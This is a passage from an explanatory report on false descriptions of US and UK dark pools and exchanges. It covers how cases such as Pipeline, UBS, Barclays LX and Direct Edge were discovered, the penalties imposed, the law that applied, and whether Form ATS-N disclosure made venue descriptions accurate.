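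The SEC found that trades with the affiliate generally did worse on the funds' usual measure than trades between two customers, although other factors may have caused much of the difference. No customer could have made that comparison, because a fund could add up its own costs but couldn't sort its trades by who was on the other side.

The SEC had held false descriptions of the pool for years. Pipeline left the affiliate out of its Form ATS until March 2010 and attached some of its misleading user guides to the form. Filing these documents did not expose the false descriptions, because checking them required evidence about who was trading. Pipeline added the affiliate at about the time Earle gave the SEC his notes, which suggests a connection but does not establish one.

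Earle's case also shows how hard it is for such a witness to stay anonymous. In April 2012 the Wall Street Journal reported that an SEC lawyer had shown one of Earle's notebooks to a Pipeline executive, who recognised the handwriting and told colleagues who the whistleblower was. Canellos replied that the lawyer had used the notebook deliberately, along with other traders' notes, and that Pipeline's executives already knew Earle had approached the SEC. Compliance Week compared the two accounts and found that they conflicted on whether the executives already knew. Even without the notebook, his former employer could have drawn up a short list of suspects, because the affiliate had only about six traders. Earle also got no reward, because he came forward before the SEC's whistleblower programme began in August 2011.

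### A trader who studied the order types

Haim Bodek had worked at Goldman Sachs and UBS and then run his own trading firm, Trading Machines. In 2011 he sent the SEC a complaint about order types on stock exchanges. His lawyers, Hagens Berman, say that the complaint prompted the SEC's case against two exchanges owned by Direct Edge, and that it took him several years and hundreds of hours of analysis. The SEC did not mention a whistleblower when it announced the case, so the only source for the connection is the law firm, which was advertising its success.

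The case concerned price sliding, in which an exchange displays an order at a different price from the one the trader chose. Suppose the lowest offer on any exchange is $20.02, and a trader sends a different exchange a bid at $20.02. US rules generally stop the second exchange from displaying a bid equal to another exchange's offer, so it can "slide" the bid and display it at $20.01. When the offer rises to $20.03, the bid can return to $20.02, and its place in the queue at that price determines how soon it trades. A hidden order that had stayed at $20.02 could be ahead of one that had slid down and come back.

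The rules of Direct Edge's two exchanges, EDGA and EDGX, described a single price sliding process. The SEC (2015) found that the exchanges actually offered three order types, called Hide Not Slide, Price Adjust and Single Re-Price. The rules did not completely or accurately describe the prices at which the exchanges ranked these orders, or describe which type had priority. Direct Edge had developed Hide Not Slide at the request of one trading firm. It asked certain high-frequency traders how the order type should work, and gave complete and accurate information to only some of its members. The exchanges settled without admitting or denying the findings.

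Direct Edge mentioned Hide Not Slide in technical specifications that all its members could read. A member who compared these with the rulebook could have noticed that they did not match. But the specifications also contained errors, so even a careful reader would not have learned exactly how the exchanges ranked the orders. Someone would have had to work that out from trading data or ask one of the firms that Direct Edge had told.

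Public rules and SEC review did not keep Direct Edge's descriptions of its order types accurate. The SEC approved the written descriptions, but the exchanges' software worked differently. The SEC sanctioned both exchanges in October 2011 over two systems incidents, yet the misdescribed order types stayed in use for another three years.

Press coverage did not bring a quick correction either. The broker Themis Trading recalls that the journalist Scott Patterson published an explanation of Hide Not Slide in 2012. Direct Edge's exchanges did not correct their rules until late 2014.

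Hagens Berman also credits Bodek with a later case against the New York Stock Exchange and two affiliated exchanges. If one man prompted both cases, few people outside the exchanges may have the skill and patience to do this work.

### Examiners with access to records

SEC examiners can ask a broker for documents that its customers never see. The SEC says an examination by its New York office, together with an investigation, revealed what UBS had hidden about its dark pool. Examinations are well suited to finding sub-penny orders, because a price of $20.011 breaks the rule regardless of intent, and a search of the order records will find it without a witness.

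Bloomberg's *SEC Pokes Hole in Argument It’s Too Slow to Get Grip* describes Whole Penny Offset, a second UBS order type with the same fault. It let users bid one cent above or below the midpoint. If the best bid is $20.00 and the best offer $20.01, the midpoint is $20.005, and one cent above that is $20.015. About 1.5 million shares traded this way between January 2009 and June 2010.

Examiners depend on the records a firm has kept. UBS failed to preserve certain order data from at least August 2008 to March 2009, and again from August to November 2010. During the second period, UBS was telling only some subscribers about PrimaryPegPlus.

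When the SEC announced the case in January 2015, it did not say when the examination took place or why the order came only then. UBS said it had fixed the problems by mid-2012, about two and a half years before the order. Andrew Ceresney, the SEC's head of enforcement, described such investigations as complex. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg that the six-year delay was "scandalous". He was counting from the earliest violations in 2008, and some of those years must have passed before the examiners arrived. Without the date of the examination, it isn't possible to say how much of the delay was due to slow detection and how much to slow enforcement.

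For *UK equity market dark pools* (2016), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) inspected dark pools without using order records or testing past transactions. Its staff collected operators' marketing material since 2014, met the operators and their customers, and asked whether the pools delivered what the operators had promised in that material. They observed no failure to comply with the rules, but found that most brokers running their own pools were weak at monitoring trading and clients' preferences. Some brokers did not classify their clients consistently. Operators had also tightened their control over marketing material after fines and allegations in the United States and elsewhere.

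An inspection like this can reveal a missing procedure or an untrained compliance department. It would probably have missed Deutsche Bank's coding error, since the bank had a ranking procedure that its staff could have described accurately.

### Measuring stale prices from outside

Aquilina, Foley and colleagues analysed the trades, which the FCA's inspectors had not done. The FCA published their paper, *Asymmetries in Dark Pool Reference Prices*, in September 2016. Two of its four authors were FCA economists and two were academics.

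The researchers combined order records from the main British exchanges with the exact times at which the dark pools' computers matched trades. The exchange data let them calculate the correct midpoint at any moment and compare it with the price of each dark trade. They counted a price as stale if it was at least two milliseconds old. They also had identifiers for the firms in each trade, so they could see which firms gained.

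The FCA reports that about 3.5% of trades used a stale price, rising to 11.5% on peak days in the worst pool. High-frequency traders were on the winning side in about 96% of their stale trades. In some cases the price was more than 11 milliseconds old, when a well-performing pool should have needed a millisecond or less. Allen & Overy adds that the researchers found stale prices in every pool they examined, and that 90% of them lasted six milliseconds or less.

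The total cost was about £4.2 million a year, which is tiny compared with the £4.9 billion in shares traded on the London Stock Exchange's order book on an average day. The FCA concluded that dark pools still offered a useful service. The small total explains why many customers never noticed a loss, but it does not excuse an operator that promised them protection from stale prices.

Two later figures should be treated with caution. The estimate of at least 4% in *Sharks in the dark* doesn't independently confirm the first paper's, because both papers come from the same line of research. Lambert (2023), in *Dark Pools “Uniquely Susceptible to Latency Arbitrage”*, gives the later paper's annual cost as £4.2 million, the same as the first paper's. He also reports an average cost of 2.4 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or £2.40 on a trade of £10,000. Aggressive orders from high-frequency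 traders caused 83% of the stale trading, so most of it was not accidental.

A subscriber could have repeated part of this work on its own trades. It would have needed price records from the exchanges and a timestamp on each trade accurate to the millisecond, because most stale prices last six milliseconds or less. Users told the FCA that some operators did not supply data that precise. The FCA also found that the most sophisticated users spotted problems quickly, while others checked their results inconsistently or not at all. Even the best-equipped subscriber could not have identified the firms on the other side of its trades or measured the pool as a whole.

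A subscriber to Barclays' LX with good data and enough trades might have discovered that the New York Stock Exchange feed was missing by checking whether stale prices were more common when the best quote was on that exchange than when it was on NASDAQ. The same test would not have found the overrides, because they did not make prices stale.

Someone with no special access to the pools' customers can sometimes measure more than a single subscriber could. In *Dancing in the dark*, Matuszewski analysed dark trading in Swiss shares on London venues. He worked for SIX Swiss Exchange, which runs a competing dark order book, and he did not state where his data came from. He found that the share of trades at stale midpoints rose from about 24% in February 2021 to about 29% in August. Many of these trades came about 2.8 or 6 milliseconds after the price had changed in Zurich. Market data takes that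 long to reach London by microwave and optical fibre respectively, so distance was the likely cause.

Matuszewski's figures are far higher than the FCA's, but the FCA studied British shares on British venues, where prices had a much shorter distance to travel. SIX had a commercial reason to publish unflattering numbers about London. The match between the delays and the two transmission times is harder to dismiss, because a rival can't easily produce it by choosing a convenient definition. Matuszewski could not show that any venue had deceived its customers, because that would have required comparing a named venue's measurements with what its operator had promised, and he left the venues anonymous.

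### Firms that already knew

ITG itself discovered that its secret trading desk, Project Omega, was improperly looking at customers' information. The desk still had access afterwards, according to the SEC's findings as reported by Business Insider. An internal audit also found the problem at Liquidnet. A company's own staff can see almost everything an outside investigator would want to see, but customers benefit only if someone acts on what they find or tells the customers about it.

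The SEC (2015) did not say in its announcement what led it to investigate ITG. According to Battea's *ITG Securities Class Action*, shareholders later alleged that ITG was under SEC investigation by autumn 2013 and had not disclosed it. If so, the investigation was under way nearly two years before the settlement and began no later than about two years after the desk closed.

### How long it took

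The table covers five cases in which we know at least part of how the false description was discovered. Delays are measured up to the first public account by a regulator.

| Venue | Period of conduct | How it came to light | Made public | Delay from start | Delay from end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | September 2004 to March 2010 | Former trader at the affiliate | October 2011 | 7 years 1 month | 1 year 7 months |
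| UBS | 2008 to mid-2012 | SEC examination | January 2015 | 6 to 7 years | About 2½ years |
| ITG | April 2010 to July 2011 | Firm noticed improper access; what alerted the SEC is unclear | August 2015 | 5 years 4 months | 4 years 1 month |
| Direct Edge | 2010 to late 2014 | Complaint from an expert trader, by his lawyers' account | January 2015 | 4 to 5 years | A few months at most |
| Barclays LX | December 2011 to June 2014 | Former employees helped the Attorney General | June 2014 | 2 years 6 months | None |

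Pipeline's end date is when it first named the affiliate in its Form ATS. The UBS dates cover all the violations in the SEC's order. UBS's hidden restriction on trading with fast firms began only in March 2010, so the delay for that restriction is just under five years.

The median delay from the start of the conduct is ITG's, at five years and four months. Barclays' delay looks much shorter than the rest partly because the Attorney General made allegations public by suing, whereas the SEC went public about the other four only after settling with them. Barclays' admissions came in early 2016, just over four years after the conduct began. A regulator that sues early warns customers sooner, but its claims have not yet been proved.

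Much of the delay came after someone told the authorities. Pipeline's conduct went on for more than five years before Earle handed over his notes, and the SEC published its order roughly 20 months later. Bodek, by contrast, complained about Direct Edge within about a year of the exchanges' registration, and the case then took three to four years. Direct Edge's customers traded under inaccurate rules for nearly all of that time.

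### The gaps that nobody found

The table includes only the five cases that someone discovered, so it can't show how common false descriptions were. Nobody knows what share of them regulators find. If it is half, five known cases imply about ten in total, and if it is one in ten, about fifty.

The table also probably understates how long gaps last. A false description that began in 2010 and has never come to light has no publication date, so its delay can't be calculated. Other operators may have noticed an error and corrected the brochure without telling anyone.

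Regulators are also more likely to learn of some kinds of false description than others. A handful of traders knew Pipeline's secret, and one of them lost his job and kept his notes. Barclays' staff argued about the bubble chart by email. A coding error that no employee has noticed produces no whistleblower or incriminating message, so such errors probably make up a smaller share of the known cases than of all false descriptions.

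The stale-price research partly avoids this problem because it did not depend on a complaint about any particular pool. But it counted late prices, which contradict a description only if the operator promised something better. The FCA did compare promises with practice at a sample of operators, including ones that nobody had accused. However, it visited them in the years after the American cases, when operators had already revised their marketing, and it did not test the trades. To estimate how often descriptions were false, someone would have had to choose venues without waiting for a complaint and compare each description with the venue's code, settings and logs.

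## What made a wrong description unlawful, and what did it cost?

The SEC could punish an operator for a false description without proving that anyone had meant to deceive. It relied mainly on Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which makes it unlawful, when offering or selling securities, to obtain money or property through an untrue statement of a material fact. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would weigh it in a decision. The section also covers statements that mislead because they omit a material fact.

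In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that the SEC can prove a violation of Section 17(a)(2) by showing negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, and does not have to show intent. Suppose an operator promises in its brochure to review traders' ratings every month, but the reviews stop in March. A salesperson who hands out the brochure in June may believe it, but the operator has still made an untrue statement that a careful firm would have caught.

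Liquidnet's first settlement shows that a firm can break a promise its staff think they are keeping. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Liquidnet, Inc* (2014), the firm promised members of its dark pool "complete anonymity". From 2009 to late 2011 it let a new sales unit see what members wanted to buy and sell. The unit's staff told companies details such as the region, size and style of investors interested in their shares. They had an informal rule against revealing identities, and refused when companies asked for names. The SEC found that they had read the promise too narrowly, because Liquidnet had to protect members' trading information as well as their names.

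The SEC also found that Liquidnet had broken the law "willfully". It explained in a footnote that a firm acts willfully if it knows what it is doing, even if it doesn't know that it is breaking a rule.

### When the filing itself broke the law

An ATS is exempt from registering as an exchange only if it complies with Regulation ATS, which requires an accurate Form ATS. An operator that filed a wrong description, or failed to update one, therefore broke the law even if no customer had read it or lost money. In 2012 eBX paid $800,000 for violating only the filing and confidentiality rules, according to *Rise in SEC Dark Pool Fines*.

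In principle, a venue that fails to meet the conditions could lose its exemption and become an unregistered exchange. The SEC instead charged Barclays and Liquidnet with the filing violation, ordered each firm not to repeat it and let both venues stay open.

Barclays broke both the anti-fraud rule and the filing rule by not properly disclosing its overrides. Because it did not adequately tell subscribers about them, its marketing of Liquidity Profiling was misleading and violated Section 17(a)(2). The overrides were also a material change to how the pool worked, and in the order, as Singer reprints it, the SEC faults Barclays for not reporting them in advance on Form ATS.

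Correcting one violation would not have corrected the other. Barclays' Form ATS was confidential, so reporting the overrides only there would not have informed subscribers. Telling subscribers but not the SEC would still have broken the filing rule.

### The Martin Act and Barclays' defence

New York's Martin Act gives the state's Attorney General broad powers to investigate and sue over securities fraud. As Kornreich explained in her Barclays ruling, the Attorney General does not have to prove that a firm intended to defraud anyone or that any customer relied on the false statement. In an ordinary fraud suit, the plaintiff has to prove both, as well as a loss. The Attorney General must still prove that the statement was material, meaning that in context it would have misled a reasonable investor. Only professional investors used LX, so Kornreich asked what a trader at a large institution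 would have considered important.

Barclays asked the court to dismiss the case in July 2014, arguing that the complaint "fails to identify any fraud" and relied mainly on snippets of brochures and news articles (Huddleston, 2014, *Barclays asks judge to dismiss N.Y.’s ‘dark pool’ lawsuit*). The bank added that its customers were sophisticated enough to judge the quality of its services for themselves, but their sophistication would not have let them see the overrides.

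Barclays also argued that the Martin Act covers lies about a security, such as a share, but not lies about the venue where people trade it. No court had decided this before. Kornreich rejected the argument on 13 February 2015. She reasoned that the investors' choice of LX was an investment decision, because the choice of venue can change the outcome of a trade and they had allegedly chosen LX to limit their exposure to high-frequency traders.

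She left the question of whether the complaint identified a fraud for a second round of argument, because the Attorney General had just filed an amended version. She dismissed a separate claim under another state law. *New York Attorney General May Face A Tough Road In Trading Case* (2015), written by lawyers in the National Law Review, suggested that the case could be hard to prove. Barclays settled before the court decided.

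Kornreich also ruled that the Martin Act covers false statements and gave the Attorney General no power to decide how a dark pool should treat its customers. An operator that let in aggressive traders and did not promise to protect customers from them would not have violated it. Vague promises also carried fairly little legal risk, given her view of words like "toxic", but a promise to exclude traders with specific, measurable characteristics could support a fraud claim.

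### Customers lost in court, but shareholders recovered money

Great Pacific Securities, a customer of LX, sued Barclays on behalf of itself and other traders. In *City of Providence, Rhode Island v. Bats Global Markets, Inc* (2015), the federal court for the Southern District of New York dismissed Great Pacific's claims, along with those of a separate group of investors. The main obstacle was reliance. Great Pacific said it would have acted differently had it known the truth, but gave no supporting details, such as examples of avoiding other venues because of high-frequency traders. It apparently kept trading in LX after the allegations came out, although the court did not base its decision on that.

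Like Kornreich, the court thought "aggressive" was a loose term, and it refused to treat Barclays' figures for aggressive trading as false merely because the Attorney General had used a different measure. Great Pacific also cited a presentation in which Barclays had said that electronic liquidity providers, its term for high-frequency traders, made up 30% of the pool, so no customer who had read it could reasonably have believed that the pool had no such traders.

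Great Pacific revised its complaint and lost again. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in *Great Pacific Securities v. Barclays Capital, Inc* (2018) that the firm had received one version of the sales presentation but had not said whether anyone there had read it. The judges also refused to make Barclays hand over internal documents first. This was fair in one respect, since Great Pacific did not need Barclays' files to know what its own staff had read. But it meant a customer could lose before seeing any of the operator's records.

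Barclays' shareholders did better, even though LX had not handled their trades. They argued that the bank's false statements had inflated its share price, which fell 7.38% the day after the Attorney General sued. The judge let them borrow heavily from the Attorney General's complaint because it was based on an investigation, according to Steptoe's *Judge Scheindlin Allows Class Action Over Barclays Dark Pool to Proceed*. Barclays agreed to pay $27 million, and the court approved the settlement on 3 June 2019, according to FinanceFeeds' *NY Court grants final approval of $27m settlement in dark pool*. Pomerantz, the shareholders' law firm, says this was more than 28% of the damages they could have recovered, so those damages would have been no more than about $96 million.

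Customers sometimes recovered money without a lawsuit. Goldman Sachs's dark pool, SIGMA-X, executed nearly 400,000 trades at the wrong prices over eight days, and some customers noticed the problem in their trading reports. Goldman repaid clients $1.67 million. In 2014 it also paid an $800,000 fine to FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, without admitting or denying the allegations. These customers could identify specific trades and calculate their loss on each, but a fund harmed by Barclays' overrides could not.

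### What the operators paid

Penalties grew quickly between 2011 and 2016. The table lists them separately from disgorgement, the repayment of gains from the misconduct. *Rise in SEC Dark Pool Fines* gives the amounts for Pipeline, Liquidnet and ITG, and ThinkAdvisor's *UBS Securities to Pay $14M to SEC Over Dark Pool Violations* (2015) breaks down the UBS settlement. The Barclays and Credit Suisse figures are from the SEC and include payments to New York.

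| Operator | Settled | Penalty | Disgorgement and interest | Total | Admitted wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | October 2011 | $1 million | None | $1 million | No |
| Liquidnet | June 2014 | $2 million | None | $2 million | No |
| UBS | January 2015 | $12 million | $2.4 million | $14.4 million | No |
| ITG | August 2015 | $18 million | $2.3 million | $20.3 million | Yes |
| Barclays | January 2016 | $70 million | None | $70 million | Yes |
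| Credit Suisse | January 2016 | $60 million | $24.3 million | $84.3 million | No |
| Deutsche Bank | December 2016 | $37 million | None | $37 million | Yes |

These amounts also cover violations other than false descriptions. Credit Suisse, for example, also executed more than 117 million illegal orders priced in fractions of a cent, and the New York Attorney General says the firm's disgorgement related to violations other than its misstatements about the pool.

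Barclays also had to let outsiders examine its business. Under the New York settlement, an independent monitor would review its electronic trading and propose reforms. The SEC required a consultant to review how the bank marketed LX and whether it complied with parts of Regulation ATS. The SEC usually also requires firms to certify in writing that they have completed such work. A monitor can look at logs and procedures that customers never see, so this remedy dealt with the original problem more directly than a fine did.

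Soon after the Attorney General sued, Barclays suspended William White, its head of electronic trading, and removed his deputy from formal supervisory roles.

### Did the penalties deter anyone?

Andrew Ceresney, the SEC's head of enforcement, said the 2016 cases showed that firms "pay a steep price when they mislead subscribers". Singer, a lawyer and longtime critic of Wall Street regulation, called the same settlements "check-book regulatory diplomacy" and said the strategy had never deterred a major firm. He wondered how soon the SEC would excuse the banks from the further restrictions that such an order can trigger. The SEC (2016) had already granted Barclays a waiver on the day of its settlement, so the bank kept its right to take part in certain private securities offerings.

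The UBS figures allow a rough test of the two views. UBS gave up $2.2 million in gains and paid a $12 million penalty, so getting caught cost it $14.2 million before interest. A firm that cared only about money would expect to break even if its chance of being caught were 15% (2.2 divided by 14.2). The same calculation for ITG gives about 10%. If the real chance was lower, the misconduct was profitable on average. Nobody knows the real chance, and the calculation leaves out customers gained through a false brochure and customers lost after a scandal.

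Liquidnet's $2 million penalty was more than the total revenue of the sales unit that used members' information, which was about $1.66 million. But the unit's revenue was less than 1% of Liquidnet's US revenue over the same period, so the penalty was at most about 1.2% of that US revenue.

Barclays' penalties and the shareholder settlement came to $97 million. In its own documents, the bank valued LX's growth at $37 million to $50 million a year, so the total was worth roughly two to two and a half years of that growth. The misconduct lasted two and a half years. Some of the growth would probably have come without the false claims, so Barclays may well have lost money by making them. It had little reason to expect that in 2011, when the SEC had just fined Pipeline $1 million.

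The timing suggests that the early fines did little to deter other venues. Barclays launched Liquidity Profiling in December 2011, two months after the Pipeline settlement. It removed its largest aggressive trader from the bubble chart in October 2012, the same month that eBX settled.

Some evidence suggests that operators later became more careful. Britain's FCA found that they had tightened control over their marketing after the fines and allegations. Some US pools also began publishing more about how they worked, but they did so by June 2014, before any of the large penalties, and the publicity around *Flash Boys* could explain the change equally well.

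Repeat cases give mixed evidence on whether penalties deterred further violations. The SEC ordered Liquidnet in 2014 not to commit further violations of the rules on filings and confidentiality, and the firm settled with the SEC again in 2025 over descriptions of its venues. Barclays settled another case in 2017. The National Law Review's *SEC Settles Charges Against Barclays Capital for Overcharging Advisory Clients* (2017) reports that Barclays had told wealth-management clients it was monitoring outside fund managers when it was not. This closely resembles the false claims about LX, but the conduct ended in December 2014, so the case can't show whether the 2016 penalty had any effect.

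Losing customers could hurt a venue more than a fine. Trading in ITG's POSIT fell by nearly 45% in the two weeks after its settlement. Some subscribers also left eBX's pool, LeveL, but the evidence there is weaker. *Rise in SEC Dark Pool Fines* links the settlement to a fall in LeveL's volume from almost 70 million shares a day in 2010 to 44 million, but the second figure covers the period up to August 2012, before eBX settled in October.

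## Did compulsory disclosure make venue descriptions accurate?

The SEC fined operators years after customers had relied on their false descriptions. In 2018 it adopted a rule meant to prevent such cases by making the descriptions public. Since early 2019, the operator of every ATS that trades listed stocks has had to file Form ATS-N, which describes in detail how the venue works and what interests the operator has in it. Customers can now read much more about these venues, but nobody has to test whether a form is true before the SEC publishes it. One operator, Liquidnet, had inaccurate forms publicly available for about five years.

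### What an operator has to publish

The form has 10 items in Part I, seven in Part II and 26 in Part III, according to Sidley's *SEC Adopts New Disclosure Regime for NMS Stock ATSs* (2018), a law firm's summary of the rule. Part I identifies the operator. An operator that amends its form must attach a copy with the changes marked, so that readers can find them without comparing the two versions.

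Part II covers the operator's conflicts of interest and the ways subscribers' trading information might leak, as The Investment Lawyer's *SEC Adopts Significant Changes to Reg ATS* (2018) explains. The operator must disclose whether its own trading desks or affiliates trade in the pool, and any advantages they have over other subscribers. It must also describe its arrangements with other trading venues, the staff and outside firms that help run the pool, and its safeguards for confidential information.

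Part III covers how the venue operates, from who may subscribe to how the operator sets fees. Several items concern what operators had hidden or misdescribed in the earlier cases.

| Item | What the operator must describe | Earlier case on the same matter |
|---|---|---|
| Part II, 1 and 2 | Trading in the pool by the operator and its affiliates | Pipeline, ITG |
| Part II, 7 | Protection of confidential trading information | UBS, eBX |
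| Part III, 7 | Order types and their attributes | UBS's PrimaryPegPlus |
| Part III, 13 and 14 | Sorting of orders into groups, and choice of counterparties | Barclays' Liquidity Profiling |
| Part III, 23 | Sources and uses of market data | Barclays' missing New York Stock Exchange feed |

Under the market data item, for example, an operator must explain where it gets its prices, how it calculates the national best bid and offer, and when it switches between sources. It should also explain how the data travel to the computer that matches orders. If Barclays had answered honestly and completely, a fund would have learned that LX got its New York Stock Exchange prices from the slower consolidated feed.

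The SEC posts the forms on its website, and any operator that has a website must link to them from it. Operators file in a machine-readable format, so an investor can search all the forms at once. The SEC's *Form ATS-N* has a warning on its first page that intentional misstatements or omissions may be crimes.

An operator must amend its form at least 30 days before any material change. To introduce a new order type on 1 June, it must file by 2 May, which gives subscribers a month to decide whether to stay. An operator that discovers its form was materially wrong when filed must correct it promptly.

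Under the old confidential Form ATS, an operator had to send the SEC copies of all the materials it gave to subscribers. Sidley notes that the new Form ATS-N drops this requirement, so SEC staff no longer automatically receive brochures they could compare with the form. That may be a small loss, since Pipeline had attached misleading user guides to its Form ATS and the false descriptions still stayed in place for years.

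### The SEC reads the form but does not test the system

The SEC has 120 days to review a new form and can take up to 120 more, according to LexBlog's *SEC Reforms Regulation ATS* (2018). During that time, its staff can ask the operator to fix problems in the form. If the SEC declares the form ineffective, an existing venue must stop trading, and a new one may not open, until a new form takes effect. Fidelity, a large broker and fund manager, warned that such a declaration would "sound the death knell" for a venue because traders would not come back.

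The SEC (2018) gave three main examples of when it would use this power. The first is a filer that is not an ATS for listed stocks. The second is a form that describes something illegal, such as accepting orders priced in fractions of a cent. The third is a form so incomplete or confusing that a reader could not understand how the venue works. A form is incomplete if it lists an order type but omits the conditions for cancelling it, and confusing if the operator claims in one place to use direct feeds and in another to use the consolidated feed.

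A venue's promise to check traders' ratings every month would pass the SEC's review, because it is complete, clear and lawful. If the venue's staff had stopped doing the checks, the disclosure would not show it. SEC staff would have to ask for records of the checks to find out, and the review process does not require them to.

The SEC's 2015 proposal went further, listing material inaccuracy among the grounds for declaring a form ineffective. SIFMA, a trade association for brokers, objected that accuracy was subjective and hard to apply consistently across firms. The SEC's Investor Advocate, who represents investors inside the agency, supported the proposal and stressed that the information had to be accurate. In the final rule, the SEC replaced accuracy with "comprehensibility" as a ground for its review but still required operators to file accurate information.

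SIFMA's argument is weak for many of the items, which are matters of fact, such as whether a venue has a direct feed from the New York Stock Exchange. Checking them would still have been hard in practice, because SEC staff would have needed to inspect the software and records of about 40 venues within a few months.

The SEC noted that its staff might still learn in discussions with an operator that a form was wrong, for example because it mentioned only one class of subscriber when the venue had several. The SEC could then start proceedings against the form, but its staff would first need to hear about the error from someone.

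The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, worried that traders would mistake an "effective" form for a government endorsement of the venue. The SEC thought the risk was small but stopped declaring forms effective anyway. A form now takes effect automatically when the SEC finishes its review or runs out of time, unless the SEC objects.

The SEC's *Form ATS-N Filings and Information* listed 51 initial forms in late 2025, including some that a new owner had filed for an existing venue. Thirty-three belonged to operating venues. The SEC had extended its review for 31 of the 51, so the staff evidently scrutinized at least some of them, but the list contained no order declaring a form ineffective. Such orders would be rare if operators rewrote their forms when the staff asked them to, and the list does not show how often that happened.

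Both of Liquidnet's stock venues were among the 31. Liquidnet filed the two forms on 8 February 2019, and they took effect after 175 and 222 days. The SEC later found that the forms had contained materially inaccurate information since at least 2019.

### The statistics that operators can withhold

A fund choosing a dark pool might care more about how often the pool's prices are stale than about how it calculates them. One commenter asked the SEC to make operators report each year how long, in microseconds, their systems took to receive market data, work out the best prices and pass them to the matching computer. The SEC acknowledged that these figures could matter to traders worried about stale prices, but refused because it had decided not to require regular performance reports. It instead told operators to explain in words how the data reach the computer.

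A specific figure is easier to check than a general description. A subscriber with good timestamps could at least compare a published figure of 400 microseconds with its own trades, whereas "We calculate the best bid and offer from direct feeds" can be true of a fast system or a slow one.

Several investors and trading firms wanted more figures. T. Rowe Price, an asset manager, asked for the share of volume in large trades and a comparison of execution prices with the national best bid and offer. The Healthy Markets Association wanted statistics on subscribers and on trading by the operator's affiliates. Liquidnet itself proposed that venues publish every trade under their own names, perhaps after 30 days.

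The SEC took what it called an incremental approach, requiring an operator to publish platform-wide statistics about orders and executions only if it already gives them to at least one subscriber. The operator may post them on its own website instead of in the form if it certifies that they are accurate. Reports on a single customer's own trading remain private.

This stops an operator from giving some subscribers better statistics than others, which improves on the practices at UBS and Direct Edge. But an operator that shares no platform-wide statistics with anyone does not have to publish any. SIFMA predicted that some venues would stop sharing figures with clients rather than publish them. The SEC expected only a few to do so and judged that the benefit to everyone else outweighed that loss.

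### Did the forms inform anyone?

The forms contain facts that were previously hard to get. Topbas and Ye, the economists who compared two kinds of off-exchange venue, checked the forms of 29 ATSs to see whom each one admitted. They found that 20 had hedge funds as subscribers, 18 had issuers (the companies whose shares trade), and 21 had principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and include many high-frequency traders. A pension fund that wants to avoid such firms can now use the forms to see which venues admit them, whereas it once had to depend on each operator's sales staff.

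The two economists were nevertheless unimpressed. They wrote that the forms give "only a tiny fraction of the overall picture" compared with what exchanges publish about their trading rules. That comparison is about the amount of detail. It doesn't show that more detail would be more accurate, and Direct Edge's public rules were wrong.

The forms are also long and mostly in prose. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, asked the SEC to let operators use tables, charts and bullet points and refer back to earlier answers, according to Mondaq's *FIF Offers Recommendations on Streamlining Form ATS-N Filings*. The group speaks for firms that want easier filing, but tables would probably help readers too. It also asked that operators be allowed to paste text from their internal documents to avoid transcription mistakes. Staff who rewrite technical documents by hand can introduce errors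 without meaning to mislead.

There is little direct evidence of how investors use the forms. Before the first forms were filed, the SEC expected investors to rely on them when deciding where to send orders, but that doesn't show that they did. Liquidnet's case offers a partial test. The SEC found that subscribers frequently asked the firm how it protected their trading information, although Liquidnet had described its protections in its public forms. Some subscribers may not have read the forms, and others may have wanted more detail or reassurance, but all of them got their answers from Liquidnet, which had also written the forms.

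### Did disclosure change trading?

The best available evidence comes from an earlier and much simpler kind of disclosure. Topbas and Ye studied rules from 2014 and 2016 that made off-exchange venues report how much they traded. Their results can suggest how traders respond to new information about venues, but they can't show the effects of Form ATS-N, which the study did not cover.

Before May 2014, the public record of US trades included the price and size of an off-exchange trade but not which venue had handled it. FINRA then began to collect each ATS's weekly volume in each stock and publish it two or four weeks later. In April 2016 it did the same for other off-exchange venues, mainly dealers.

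The economists compared the change at venues affected by each rule with the change at unaffected venues over the same months. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affects all venues equally, such as a volatile month. They had data on ten ATSs from March to August 2014 for the first rule, and on 20 dealers from February to July 2016 for the second.

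The main measure of trading cost was the effective spread, which is twice the difference between the price of a trade and the midpoint when the venue received the order. A buyer who pays $20.02 when the midpoint is $20.01 has an effective spread of two cents. After the 2014 rule, effective spreads on ATSs rose by 12.8% relative to the comparison group. After the 2016 rule, spreads at the dealers fell by 11.7%. With those changes, a two-cent spread would become about 2.26 cents on an ATS and 1.77 cents with a dealer.

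To find the reason, they split the effective spread into two parts. The realised spread compares the trade price with the midpoint five minutes later, and approximates what the other side of the trade earned. The rest is price impact, which measures how far the midpoint moved in the trader's favour. If the midpoint has risen to $20.015 five minutes after the buyer's trade, one cent of the two-cent spread is realised spread and one cent is price impact. A large price impact means the people sending orders tended to know where the price was going.

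Realised spreads did not change after either rule. Price impact rose by 8.8% on ATSs and fell by 12.0% at dealers, so well-informed traders seem to have moved towards the ATSs. Topbas and Ye attribute this to the legal difference between the two kinds of venue. Published volumes show everyone where a stock trades most, and informed traders act on this quickly because they usually choose venues themselves. An ATS must follow its fixed rules, so it can do less than a dealer to keep their orders out.

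Other results fit this account. Trades became faster at both kinds of venue. But price improvement, which is how much better a customer's price is than the best public quote, fell by 12.1% to 24.3% on ATSs and rose by 15.3% to 20.0% at dealers. ATSs that had offered plenty of trading in a stock lost 27% to 32% of their market share in it.

There are good reasons to doubt the exact figures for ATSs. The sample leaves out five of the ten largest because they had no separate reports on execution quality. It includes Barclays' LX, which the New York Attorney General sued in June 2014, in the middle of the six months. *Flash Boys* had come out that spring. Both events could have driven some customers out of dark pools and left a higher proportion of informed traders behind, even without the new rule. The comparison group is also not fully independent, because many traders who leave an ATS would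 move to the exchanges and dealers in that group.

If the result holds even roughly, accurate disclosure can make a venue worse for some of its customers, because fast and well-informed traders read the published data too. A regulator therefore can't treat a change in trading results after a disclosure rule, for better or worse, as proof of whether the disclosures were true. The possible harm to some customers doesn't justify letting operators mislead people.

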